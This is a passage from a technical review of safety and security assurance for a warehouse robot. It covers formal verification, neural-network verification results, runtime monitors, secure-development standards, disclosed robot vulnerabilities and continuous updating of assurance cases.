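| High-voltage controller of a painting robot | Voltage follows its setting; the setting and output go to zero when the power supply is off | FDR | 7 states, 10 transitions |
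| Safety monitor of an underwater vehicle | The software never reaches a state from which it can't continue (deadlock) | Isabelle | 5 states, 18 transitions |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | It answers requests for images, can reach its planning step, and never deadlocks or loops endlessly | FDR | 25 states, 35 transitions |

The mail robot starts with 20 units of charge and uses one per move. Its first requirement is that the probability of running out of charge at any one office is below 0.5. PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices, in about 40 seconds each. The small diagram had expanded to 643,972 states because the tool tracks combinations of values such as position and charge. The requirement is weak because a robot that always ran out of charge, but was equally likely to do so at each office, would pass with a probability of only 0.125 at each.

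A proof in the theorem prover Isabelle shows that the underwater vehicle's monitor can't deadlock. The model checker FDR could not check this model directly because it contains real-valued quantities. The generated formulas led to the same verdicts as those experts had written by hand in earlier studies.

The automated steps took less than 0.7 seconds per machine. Rewriting a requirement took an engineer 5 to 10 minutes. Writing a formula and updating the case by hand would have taken about 4 to 12 minutes. The first check therefore saves little time, and the main gain comes when the design changes and engineers have to repeat the checks. If a check fails, the case records the failure, but engineers have to open the verification tool to find out why. Yan and colleagues checked only models, report no trials on physical robots, and say their examples are smaller than industrial ones.

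### A robot that inspects a nuclear store

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies RoboChart and PRISM to an illustrative mission in which a wheeled robot visits four points in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. A separate program, the safety wrapper, sits between the navigation software and the motors. It slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold. If radiation passes a higher threshold, it halts the robot until someone retrieves it.

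The team wrote formulas requiring, for example, that each radiation reading leads to the right speed command and that operators can't override the wrapper in its two restricted modes. FDR showed that the wrapper, whose model had only 209 states, can't deadlock and is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. A proof that the robot always halts would not show that halting is safe, because somebody may have to go in to fetch the robot if it stops beside the radiation source.

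For PRISM, the team assumed a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move. A mission has at most four moves, so the overall chance can't exceed about 3.9%. If the true figure were 3% per move, the limit would be 11.5%. PRISM can calculate what follows from the assumed figure, but checking whether that figure is realistic requires observations of a robot.

One formula in the study does not match its description. The team describes a PRISM property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers the emergency mode. The published formula instead requires that, with probability 1, a critical reading and the emergency mode occur together at some point in a mission. The team assumed a 2% chance of a critical reading after each move, so fewer than 8% of missions would ever have one. The formula would therefore be false even if the wrapper worked perfectly. Ready-made templates reduce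 the risk of such errors, but a person still has to compare each formula with the requirement.

The team's plug-in, PRISM2GSN, rebuilds part of the assurance case automatically. Whenever an engineer saves the properties file, the plug-in reruns PRISM and generates a GSN argument with a sub-claim for each property and the result beneath it. Changing the robot's model doesn't trigger a rerun, so an engineer has to save the properties file again afterward. Engineers link the FDR results by hand. The study involved no hardware trials, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave runtime monitoring and learned components to future work.

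### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

In a RoboChart model of the warehouse robot, "person detected" would be an input event. FDR could prove that the robot brakes after the event, but not that the event occurs whenever a person is there. To prove that, the developers would need a formula for "this picture contains a person", which nobody can write.

Neural-network verifiers usually try to prove a narrow property called local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of a given image would alter the network's answer. The verifier calculates the range of values that each layer could produce under these changes. If the resulting range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and repeats the calculation.

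*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verification tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

Verification tools do best on small networks whose inputs have a clear meaning. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the positions and motion of the aircraft, so engineers can state what the advice should be across a range of situations. Early attempts to verify these networks sometimes took days or never finished. In 2026 the three best tools settled all 186 problems, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

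Results for images are much more limited. On two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, which sort tiny pictures into 100 classes, the best tool settled 160 of 200 problems. The organisers also describe a network, trained to make proofs easier, that correctly classified 83.5% of another set of tiny pictures. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier proved that the answer was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a comparable network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

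Even a successful proof covers very little of what a robot's camera records. One benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The warehouse robot travels 15 centimetres between pictures, 15,000 times as far. Another benchmark uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLO that takes 52-by-52-pixel pictures. The property to be proved is that small disturbances don't make the network lose an object it has already found. A proof of this kind for one picture of a crouching worker would not apply to a different worker, or to the same worker a step closer.

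Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers found that 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. They found no such answers from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers created with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want to require a proof with each positive answer so that a separate program can check the answer.

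### A simple monitor over a learned controller

Engineers can't verify the whole network, so they often limit the harm it can do. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture for learned controllers. While the learned controller is in control, a monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over. The monitor switches to the simpler controller before that stops being true. The safety wrapper in the nuclear store works similarly.

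With this arrangement, the proof can hold whatever the network outputs, but only if the monitor has its own source of information. If the warehouse robot's monitor relied on the detector to find people, it would miss anyone the detector missed. SMIRK's guard against unfamiliar images is also a monitor, but it is a learned network, so developers have to support it with tests. The machine also needs a safe state to fall back on, such as stopping, which a warehouse robot can usually do but an aircraft in flight can't.

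### A speed limit from the laser scanner

The warehouse robot's scanner already stops it for anything within 1.5 metres, which is too late when someone is walking towards it. The developers could replace this rule with a speed limit that depends on the clear distance ahead. The monitor would allow a speed *v* only if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *u*(*t* + *v*/*b*) + *m* ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the measured distance to the nearest object in the robot's path, *t* the reaction time and *b* the braking deceleration. The first two terms give the robot's stopping distance. The third is the distance a person walking at speed *u* covers before the robot stops, and *m* allows for measurement error. The table uses the robot's reaction time of 0.4 seconds, its deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a margin of 0.1 metres.

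| Robot's speed (metres per second) | Clear distance needed if the object stands still | Clear distance needed if it may walk towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.45 m | 3.69 m |
| 1.0 | 0.83 m | 2.54 m |
| 0.5 | 0.38 m | 1.56 m |
| 0.3 | 0.25 m | 1.21 m |

The scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so the monitor has to treat anything in the path as something that might walk towards the robot. The robot would therefore slow down for every parked pallet, though it could still approach one at 0.3 metres per second because the assurance case doesn't class contact at that speed as harmful. Deliveries would be slower, but the developers would depend much less on the network. If the network missed someone walking towards the robot, a harmful strike would follow only if one of the monitor's assumptions also failed.

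The developers could use a theorem prover to show that the robot always stops in time, and a model checker to show that no command from the network can cancel the braking. The attempt might expose a mistake in the rule. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1 metre per second with a person 2.54 metres ahead, exactly the distance it needs, and the network is accelerating it at 1 metre per second squared. By the time the brakes act, 0.4 seconds later, the robot has reached 1.4 metres per second. It brakes but still strikes the person at about 0.58 metres per second, almost twice the harmful speed. To correct the rule, the developers have to calculate the limit from the highest speed the robot could reach during the reaction time.

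The corrected theorem still rests on assumptions that need other evidence.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve the stated deceleration | A heavy load, worn tyres or spilt oil | Brake tests in the worst permitted conditions |
| The robot reacts within 0.4 seconds | A busy computer delays the command | Timing analysis and measurements |
| The scanner detects everyone in the path | Dark trousers reflect too little laser light | Scanner trials with varied clothing and postures |
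| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second | Someone runs at 3 metres per second, so the robot needs 5.65 metres at full speed | Measured speeds and site rules |
| Nobody enters the path too close to the robot | A worker steps out from behind shelving | Measured sight lines; crawling at blind corners |
| Nobody tampers with the scanner or the limit | An intruder changes the software | Security evidence |

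Some of these failures could occur when the network also misses a person, since a worker in dark clothing may be hard for both the camera and the scanner to detect.

### The gap between the model and the machine

The main objection to formal evidence is that the proof concerns a model and not the machine. On an oily floor, the robot doesn't stop in time, even though the stopping theorem still holds for the model. Programmers may also make a mistake when they turn the model into code. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a network's output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it.

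One way to tie a proof more closely to the machine is to check the machine's source code. Yan and colleagues describe earlier work with AutoCert, a tool that checks source code generated from a model and produces certificates that another program can verify. This addresses programming errors but not physical faults such as worn tyres.

Engineers can also check the assumptions while the machine is working. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose monitors that detect when an assumption fails and reopen the affected claim in the assurance case. The warehouse robot could measure its deceleration at every stop and lower its top speed if the brakes weaken. But it would detect an oil spill only after braking on it, so developers would still need a margin for the first stop.

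Even an imperfect model of the machine also helps engineers find mistakes. The acceleration mistake, for example, is in the rule itself, and the developers could confirm it by running the machine at a dummy a few times.

The objection still stands after these replies, because the proof can't justify more confidence than the developers have in its assumptions. But the proof does change what they have to test. They can measure braking, timing and scanner range directly, which is much easier than waiting for a rare sequence of commands. The proof is less help with an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as that the robot never reverses.

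## Security evidence from the development lifecycle

The proof that the warehouse robot stops in time assumes that nobody tampers with the laser scanner or the speed limit. Brake tests and timing measurements can't support that assumption, so the developers have to rely on the records they keep while following a secure-development lifecycle. The robot's assurance case cites these records under sub-claim 4, which rules out tampering.

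### The record each practice leaves

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft revision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of secure-development practices. It lists the tasks in each practice, with examples of how to carry them out. The table applies the main practices to the robot.

| Practice | Record for the warehouse robot | What the record leaves open |
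|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Possible attackers, such as a visitor to Hall A or an intruder on the site's network, with their routes and the harm they could do | Whether the list is complete |
| Security requirements | Rules such as "only the navigation computer may send speed commands", each traced to a threat, with reasons for any exception | Whether the rules are strong enough |
| Secure coding and review | Coding rules, reviewers' comments, warnings from code-checking tools and the response to each | Flaws that reviewers and tools overlooked |
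| Dependency inventory (software bill of materials) | Name, version and origin of each outside component | Flaws in those components that nobody has published |
| Fuzzing (feeding the software random or malformed inputs) | Inputs tried, crashes and repairs | Inputs nobody tried |
| Penetration testing (skilled testers imitate attackers) | Scope, time spent, findings and retests | What a more patient attacker would find |
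| Signed builds | A digital signature on each release and a log of who approved it | Whether the code was sound when somebody signed it |
| Vulnerability handling | Reports received, assessments, fixes and dates | Flaws nobody reported |
| Patching | The version on each robot and the date of each update | Whether the patch affected safety |

The threat model is the security counterpart of the hazard log, and it goes out of date as the design changes. *DevSecOps System Assurance* (Sanders, Ellison and Woody, 2021) describes a way to keep it current. When planning each piece of work, the team checks whether it adds a component, process, data flow or trust boundary, and extends the threat model if so. If the robot's developers added a tablet app for summoning robots, they would have to consider who else could send a summons.

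A software bill of materials is most useful after release. When somebody publishes a flaw in an image-decoding library, the maker can search the bill of materials to find which robots contain that library. Without one, engineers would have to inspect each release.

Test records are harder to interpret for security than for safety. Suppose a robot's software fails only when a message contains one particular four-byte value. Ten million random messages would have about a 0.2% chance of including it. If none of them causes a failure, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 3 in 10 million for random messages. That bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who has read the code and sends the value on the first attempt. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest using source code and design records to plan the tests, so that testers start out knowing at least as much as a well-informed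 attacker.

### Three standards and their current editions

IEC 62443-4-1 suits the warehouse robot best, because it covers products for industrial automation. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018) contains 47 requirements in eight practices. The maker must produce a threat model, run vulnerability and penetration tests, and deliver patches promptly. The standard also specifies how independent the testers must be from the developers. An assessor can take each requirement in turn and look for the record that meets it.

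The SSDF groups its practices under preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Booth and colleagues expect each producer to choose practices according to risk, cost and feasibility, rather than treat the SSDF as a checklist. A maker's statement that it "follows the SSDF" is therefore weak evidence until the maker lists the tasks it carried out and its reasons for omitting the rest. The SSDF draft maps most tasks to IEC 62443-4-1 requirements, so a maker can use one threat model for both documents.

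*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. Engineers rate each risk by how feasible the attack is and how much harm it would cause. Vehicle makers and suppliers agree in writing who does which security work. The standard comes closest to the assurance cases described here because it includes a "cybersecurity case", defined as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that risks are not unreasonable.

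| | IEC 62443-4-1 | NIST SSDF and AI profile | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Industrial automation and control | Any software; the profile adds AI models | Road vehicles |
| Form | Requirements for the developer | Recommendations to adapt | Requirements, each linked to a documented result |
| Machine learning | No dedicated practice | Data, weights and model testing | No dedicated clause |
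| Overall argument | Left to the maker | Left to the maker | Cybersecurity case |
| Published edition | 2018 | Version 1.1 (2022); profile (2024) | 2021 |

SIST's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) contains a draft European amendment intended to align IEC 62443-4-1 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The amendment, issued in March 2026, adds a practice on security risk management, a requirement for secure default settings, a policy on handling vulnerabilities and four grades of security testing.

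NIST planned to finish version 1.2 of the SSDF by 31 March 2026, according to its slides on the update. However, NIST's project page *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change of scope. Companion documents on assurance levels and on verification were due in early 2026, according to HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025). ISO is also replacing its guidance for auditors. Its draft *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* covers the evidence companies should provide during an audit.

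### Message traffic, service life, physical access and fleets

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that carries messages between a robot's programs, for instance from the navigation program to the motors. In the original ROS, any program that could reach the robot's network could read these messages or send its own. Its successor, ROS 2, has a security layer called SROS 2, which developers have to switch on. It gives programs certificates, encrypts their messages and restricts which messages each may send. Developers write these permissions and can use them in the assurance case to show that only the navigation program may command the motors. An attacker who takes over the navigation program can still command the motors, because the program keeps its permissions.

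Robots also stay in service longer than most software. Long-term releases of ROS 2 receive about five years of fixes, while a warehouse may keep a robot for fifteen. The draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-1 defines a "security support period", and ISO/SAE 21434 has a clause on the end of security support. The robot's developers should include the date security support ends in the context of sub-claim 4, because the patching records are no longer evidence for the claim from that date.

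People in Hall A can touch the robot, including its service port and sensors. Signed software helps if the robot checks the signature each time it starts. Other protection, such as a locked charging room, depends on the site. IEC 62443-4-1 requires the maker to document the protection it expects from the surroundings. In the assurance case, each expectation becomes an assumption that the customer has to keep true.

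An intruder on a server that directs 200 robots could send the same dangerous command to all of them, whereas a worn brake endangers people near one robot. The vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 leaves back-end servers out of scope, and Krzeszewski reports that the second edition will too. A robot maker that borrows this standard therefore needs separate evidence about its server. It can also limit the damage by enforcing the speed limit inside each robot, where commands from the server can't change it.

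### Flaws disclosed in robots since 2025

Researchers have found failures of basic security practice in robots already on sale. In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Chinese company Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dog with an undocumented remote-access service that let anyone with the right key control the robots over the internet. Unitree then shut the service down.

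In September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect newer Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, so someone nearby could take full control of one, and a compromised robot could attack others within range. The researchers said they contacted Unitree in May and it stopped replying in July. After they published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics also examined a G1 that year and found that it sent data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner.

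In August 2025 a researcher using the name BobDaHacker reported a flaw in the fleet-management service of Pudu Robotics, which makes delivery robots for restaurants and hospitals. The service did not properly check whether a user was authorized to control a particular robot, according to the report. Pudu fixed the flaw after the researcher alerted some of its large customers.

In the same month, Mobile Industrial Robots, a Danish maker of warehouse robots, disclosed flaws in software versions before 3.0.0. One of them let a logged-in user run commands on the robot's underlying computer.

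Existing practices address most of these problems. Booth and colleagues list a ban on hard-coded secrets among their examples of secure settings and recommend a disclosure programme with a team to answer reports. A complete inventory should have listed the Go1's remote-access service. These cases can't show how common such flaws are, because researchers choose which robots to examine and cheap, popular models are easier to obtain. For the same reason, a lack of published flaws is weak evidence that a robot is secure.

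### Poisoned data, tampered weights and misleading inputs

NIST's AI profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), extends the SSDF to machine learning. It was written for large general-purpose models, but much of it also applies to the robot's detector.

An attacker poisons training data by adding or changing examples so that the network learns something its developers did not intend. Corrupted labels might train the detector to ignore anyone wearing a certain mark. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal this, because none of the test pictures contain the mark and the measured miss rate stays the same.

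In their profile, Booth and colleagues recommend that developers analyse data for poisoning and tampering before using it, a task they rate as high priority. Developers should also track where the data came from. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always possible, and recommend documenting any data of unknown origin. In the robot's assurance case, developers should record each dataset of unknown origin as a doubt about sub-claim 4 that they have to answer.

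Tampering with finished weights is easier to detect. Developers can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does, and sign it. Whenever the robot starts, it hashes its own copy of the weights and compares the result with the signed hash. A match shows that the robot has the weights the developers released, but those weights could still come from poisoned training data. The profile also recommends storing weights separately from training data and restricting who can access them. A maker that buys a model should scan and test it for malicious content before using it.

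Inputs crafted to mislead perception are the hardest of these threats to cover. An attacker who wears a specially designed pattern doesn't need access to the robot's software, so signatures and passwords offer no protection. The profile recommends including deliberately misleading examples in training and testing, and retesting the model after any retraining. Such testing supports claims only about the kinds of pattern the developers tried. The proofs available for image networks add little, because they cover tiny changes to pixels and a printed pattern can change much of the image.

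The profile also leaves deployment and operation out of scope, so the developers need other guidance for protecting the robot while it is in use. The speed limit based on the laser scanner helps, because a pattern that confuses the camera doesn't normally change a distance measured by laser. Attackers can try to mislead the laser scanner too, so the developers have to test it against deliberate interference as well as dark clothing.

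### Working back from losses to attacks

Developers often build a threat model by going through the components and asking how someone could misuse each. STPA-Sec starts from the harm instead. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of hazard analysis developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to security. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe its use at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) of Carnegie Mellon University. For the warehouse robot, the analysis would run as follows:

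1. The loss to prevent is injury to a person.
2. One hazard that could lead to it is the robot moving too fast to stop before it reaches someone.
3. An unsafe control action that creates this hazard is a command to speed up while a person is within stopping distance.
4. Low sun could cause that command by blinding the camera, and an intruder could cause it by sending false messages.

Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one change may prevent both. For example, a speed limit that doesn't depend on the camera protects people whether the camera is blinded by low sun or by a deliberately aimed lamp. The argument has limits, because some attacks, such as stealing the key that the maker uses to sign software, have no obvious accidental counterpart.

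The SEI team tried the method in a wargame in which a swarm of drones guarded a base's perimeter. One person supervised the drones through an AI agent, and a vision model looked for intruders. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers used a modified version of STPA-Sec and had incomplete knowledge of the system.

Both teams identified the same four kinds of loss, but the defenders listed injury first and the attackers the loss of sensitive information. They also identified most of the same hazards, though the defenders overlooked one, that a drone might become uncontrollable.

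The attackers devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, or 52%. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded, together 48% of the total. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but no team used another method for comparison. The exercise gives stronger evidence that one team's threat model can miss half the attacks another team devises, even when both start from the same losses.

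The wargame was also no substitute for technical testing. The teams could not settle whether a pattern designed to fool the vision model would work, and concluded that someone had to try it in practice. For the warehouse robot, a wargame would be a good way to look for gaps in the threat model before penetration testing.

### When an attacker links two failures

If the robot's network and scanner fail independently, both miss a person in about one encounter in 10 million. If an intruder could disable both, and did so during one encounter in 100,000, both would miss a person about 100 times as often.

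The developers can't measure how often such an attack will happen, because that depends on what an intruder wants and finds, but the calculation shows how rare attacks would have to be for the original figure to remain valid. Improving either sensor would hardly change the result, since almost all the risk now comes from the computer both sensors share.

The developers could fix this by running the scanner's speed limit on its own small controller, which the main computer can't reprogram. An intruder who takes over the main computer could still blind the camera and send false commands, but the speed limit would apply. The assurance case needs evidence for this separation, such as a wiring review and tests in which the main computer sends the worst commands it can. It also needs to cover whatever the two computers still share, including the power supply, the technician's laptop and the maker's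 signing key.

### Fast patches and slow certificates

Suppose an assessor has spent three months certifying version 4.2 of a robot's software when somebody publishes a flaw in its network library. The maker fixes the library in two days and releases version 4.3. Customers must then either run software that nobody has certified or leave their robots open to attack until the assessor certifies the new version.

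Even a small patch can affect safety, so the assessor has reason to be careful. If the patch adds encryption that delays the stop command by 0.1 seconds, the robot travels another 15 centimetres before it brakes. It then stops in 1.5 metres instead of 1.35, which makes sub-claim 3 false.

If the network library runs only on the main computer and the speed limit runs on its own controller, the maker can argue that the patch leaves the certified function unchanged. The assessor has to check the separation between the computer and the controller, and the affected messages, instead of the whole robot. Until that check is complete, the customer could disconnect the robots from the network or hold them to 0.3 metres per second. The safety case should already contain the evidence for these temporary measures, since nobody will have time to collect it during an attack.

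Recovery from a bad patch creates another conflict. Booth and colleagues recommend releasing updates in stages and reverting to the last working version if an update fails, but also preventing unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions. The robot's last certified version may be the vulnerable one, so the maker has to decide in advance who may restore it and under what restrictions. Booth and colleagues also prefer that customers control updates, which lets a warehouse avoid patching mid-shift but may leave some robots unpatched for months.

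Security controls can cause harm. A password can protect a robot's settings menu, but a worker must be able to press the emergency stop without one. Making the robot stop whenever it loses contact with the server protects people, but it also lets anyone who can jam the radio stop work in the warehouse. The draft amendment to IEC 62443-4-1 includes safety functions among a product's "essential functions". Developers can use this category to identify what a security control must never block.

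### Ways to join the safety and security arguments

The robot's safety case includes security as a sub-claim of safety. A reviewer can then see in one place how an intruder could defeat the brakes, but attacks that hurt nobody, such as the theft of building maps, don't fit naturally into the case. The developers also have to reopen the case whenever somebody publishes a relevant security flaw.

Another option is to keep two cases and link them. The safety case would include the assumption that nobody can alter the speed limit, and the security case would have to support that assumption as a claim. Each team could then revise its case at its own pace. But the assumption and the claim might not match. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity case is an argument that risks are "not unreasonable", which is weaker than a claim that nobody can change the limit. The teams therefore have to agree on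 the exact wording and on what the robot should do if the security claim fails.

Developers can also build a single argument from a joint analysis of safety and security. With STPA-Sec, they could list accidental and malicious causes under each hazard and check every protection against both. This makes conflicts such as the locked emergency stop easier to notice. The analysis requires people who understand both fields, and security work doesn't always include safety from the start. Sanders and colleagues recommend beginning the threat model and the assurance case together during planning, but they leave safety assurance for future work.

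For a robot that needs frequent patches, linked safety and security cases built on a joint analysis are probably the most practical option. Developers can then record a newly published flaw as a defeater in the security case, which also suspends any safety claim that depends on the security claim it undermines. If the inventory shows that the flawed library runs only on the main computer, and tests show that this computer can't change the speed limit, the developers can quickly restore the claim about the limit. They still have to patch the library, because an intruder could use the flaw to defeat other protections that depend on the main computer.

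## Keeping the case valid when the software changes

A robot goes through many changes after its release, such as a patched network library. The warehouse robot's assurance case covers only one release, so if the maker issues new software every week, the case soon describes a version that is no longer in use.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists less obvious changes that can undermine a case, such as a recalibrated sensor, a different load, a rearranged workspace or a new group of users. Any of these can make a claim false without the robot showing signs of failure. Minor changes may need only a few targeted tests, but a change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or people's exposure to hazards may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

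Companies mostly update their safety cases by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research that found this work costly and error-prone. It also found that engineers tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects, so they may repeat tests unnecessarily.

### Building the case into the pipeline

A development pipeline already builds, trains, tests and releases each version automatically. Developers can extend it to maintain the assurance case as well:

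1. The pipeline stores every test result with hashes of the code, weights, training data and settings behind it, so nobody can mistake the result for evidence about another version.
2. Engineers link each claim to the tests, proofs and records that support it, and to the parts of the robot it describes.
3. When somebody changes a part, software follows the links to the claims that depend on it. In the framework that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, this analysis sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then plan a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each claim that is no longer valid or has become uncertain.
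4. The pipeline reruns the automatic tests and blocks the release if any claim has lost its support. Missing evidence counts as a failure.
5. People review whatever software can't judge, such as whether new training pictures are representative, and record their decisions with the version they reviewed.

Some of the tools needed to keep a case valid already exist. The PRISM2GSN plug-in, for example, regenerates formal evidence when an engineer changes a property. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of machine-learning operations (MLOps), the practice of running learned models through automated pipelines. Several of the designs it describes block a release when evidence is missing. One combines the hashes of the data, scripts, settings and weights into a single code, so that an undocumented change to any of them can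 be detected.

Analyzing a change depends on the links between claims and components, and clear interfaces reduce how much developers have to analyze. Zheng and colleagues point out that an updated component may need only local checks if it still meets its interface contract, but a change to the boundary between components may invalidate several claims. For instance, if the robot's new network stopped reporting how far away a person is, the developers would have to re-examine everything that uses that distance.

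Unnecessary links cause false alarms. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that relies on engineers to remove these links by hand. A missing link is more dangerous because the pipeline then leaves a claim marked as valid when it no longer is.

### Release phases at the SEI, events at DNV

The SEI's reference model for DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations in one pipeline, covers a release from planning to monitoring. Sanders and colleagues place control gates between the phases, where people or software decide whether a release may move on. During planning, the team writes the claims, identifies the evidence it will need and decides how to measure progress. Each later phase adds data, such as code scans during the build and attack tests before release. A new team begins with people at the gates and automates the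 repeatable checks as it gains experience. Penetration testers often write reports in formats that the pipeline can't process, so the team needs a procedure for including those reports in the decision.

Sanders and colleagues suggest that gates use severity scores for security flaws and confidence levels for the assurance case. Since an overall confidence level can hide one weak claim, a robot maker should check each claim at the gate. The maker would also have to add the safety claims, which the model does not yet cover.

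In *AssuranceOps*, DNV, which sells assurance services, proposes basing reviews of the case on events instead of phases. A review would take place whenever the system changes, somebody detects a problem or new evidence affects confidence in a claim. Its example is a ship that uses a vision model to detect obstacles. The top claim is that the ship can navigate safely in fog, which requires both the vision model and the navigation system to cope with poor visibility. The pipeline supplies test and monitoring results to the case, which determines what the pipeline should test and monitor. A visit to an unfamiliar port can therefore reopen a claim even if nobody has changed the software.

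DNV says this approach avoids costly recertification by limiting new work to the affected modules, but it offers no trial results and has a commercial interest in the method. Reacting to events is still a useful addition to the SEI model, because a warehouse can change between software releases.

### Retraining the detector for a new vest

Suppose several warehouses buy new high-visibility vests with large dark diamonds that break up the outline of the body, and the robot's network detects their wearers too late. The detection claim is now false for the release already in use. The maker first has to ask customers to withdraw the vests or limit the robots to 0.3 metres per second, because blocking the next release would not change the robots already in the aisles.

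The developers then collect pictures of the vest and retrain the network, without changing its structure or any other software. The table shows how retraining affects the case.

| Part of the case | Status | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping calculation and walking speeds | Valid | None, unless the vest changes how people move |
| Records of the training data | Invalid | Describe the new pictures; explain why the old data requirements missed the vest |
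| Detection results | Invalid | Rerun all the tests, with new vest pictures that the developers have not seen; repeat the hall trials |
| Proof of the stop logic; brake tests | Valid | None |
| Reaction time of 0.4 seconds | Uncertain | Rerun the timing test |
| Laser scanner trials | Uncertain | Repeat with people wearing the vest |
| Security | Partly invalid | Sign the new weights; check who supplied the pictures; extend the threat model if customers' robots now send recordings |

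The scanner is easy to overlook because its software did not change. A tool that follows links from changed files would leave the scanner's trials marked as valid. But those trials did not include the vest's reflective strips, which can distort a laser's distance readings. Someone has to enter the vest as a change to the robot's surroundings before the pipeline can find this claim.

The developers must rerun all the detection tests, not only those with the vest, because retraining can alter how the network handles everyone else. Suppose the verification team stages difficult encounters and gets these results:

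| Staged encounters | Number | Missed by old network | Missed by new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, ordinary clothing | 20,000 | 12 | 10 |
| Upright, new vest | 2,000 | 60 | 2 |
| Crouching | 1,000 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 23,000 | 75 | 21 |

Total misses fall by 72%, but the new network misses nine crouching people, up from three. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against releasing an update merely because its average score has improved. The increase in missed crouching people could be due to chance, however. If the two networks were equally good at detecting crouching people and never missed the same one, the new network would have at least nine of the twelve misses about 7% of the time.

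A pipeline that blocks only statistically significant declines, at the usual 5% level, would release this network, while one that blocks any increase in misses would stop it and many harmless updates. The reviewer has to decide whether to order more tests with crouching people, send the network back for retraining, or release it with a lower speed limit where people often crouch. The reviewer also has to judge whether vest pictures from a few warehouses represent the rest, and how much the old network's service record still counts.

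*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends claims that compare each new version with the previous one. Such comparisons can hide a slow decline. If each weekly release is allowed to miss 5% more people than the last, the miss rate can grow to 2.65 times its original value in 20 weeks. Developers should therefore also compare each release with the version the assessor originally approved. Outside approval may take longer than the pipeline's own checks, although medical-device makers can get some changes authorised in advance and UN rules cover software updates for vehicles.

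### Safety performance indicators

The maker could have learned about the vest from the robots' own recordings. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety performance indicator as a metric, backed by evidence, that uses a threshold to test a claim in the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* explains that a value beyond the threshold means the claim has been violated. Average delivery time is not a safety performance indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

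*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds that an indicator needs a stated exposure, such as a number of hours or encounters. For example, a limit of "no more than one missed person" is meaningless until the developers specify how many people the robot encounters.

Lagging indicators count harm and failures that have already happened, while leading indicators count warning signs. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a report on automated vehicles in Britain, recommends using both, because a single measure based on traffic statistics is not enough.

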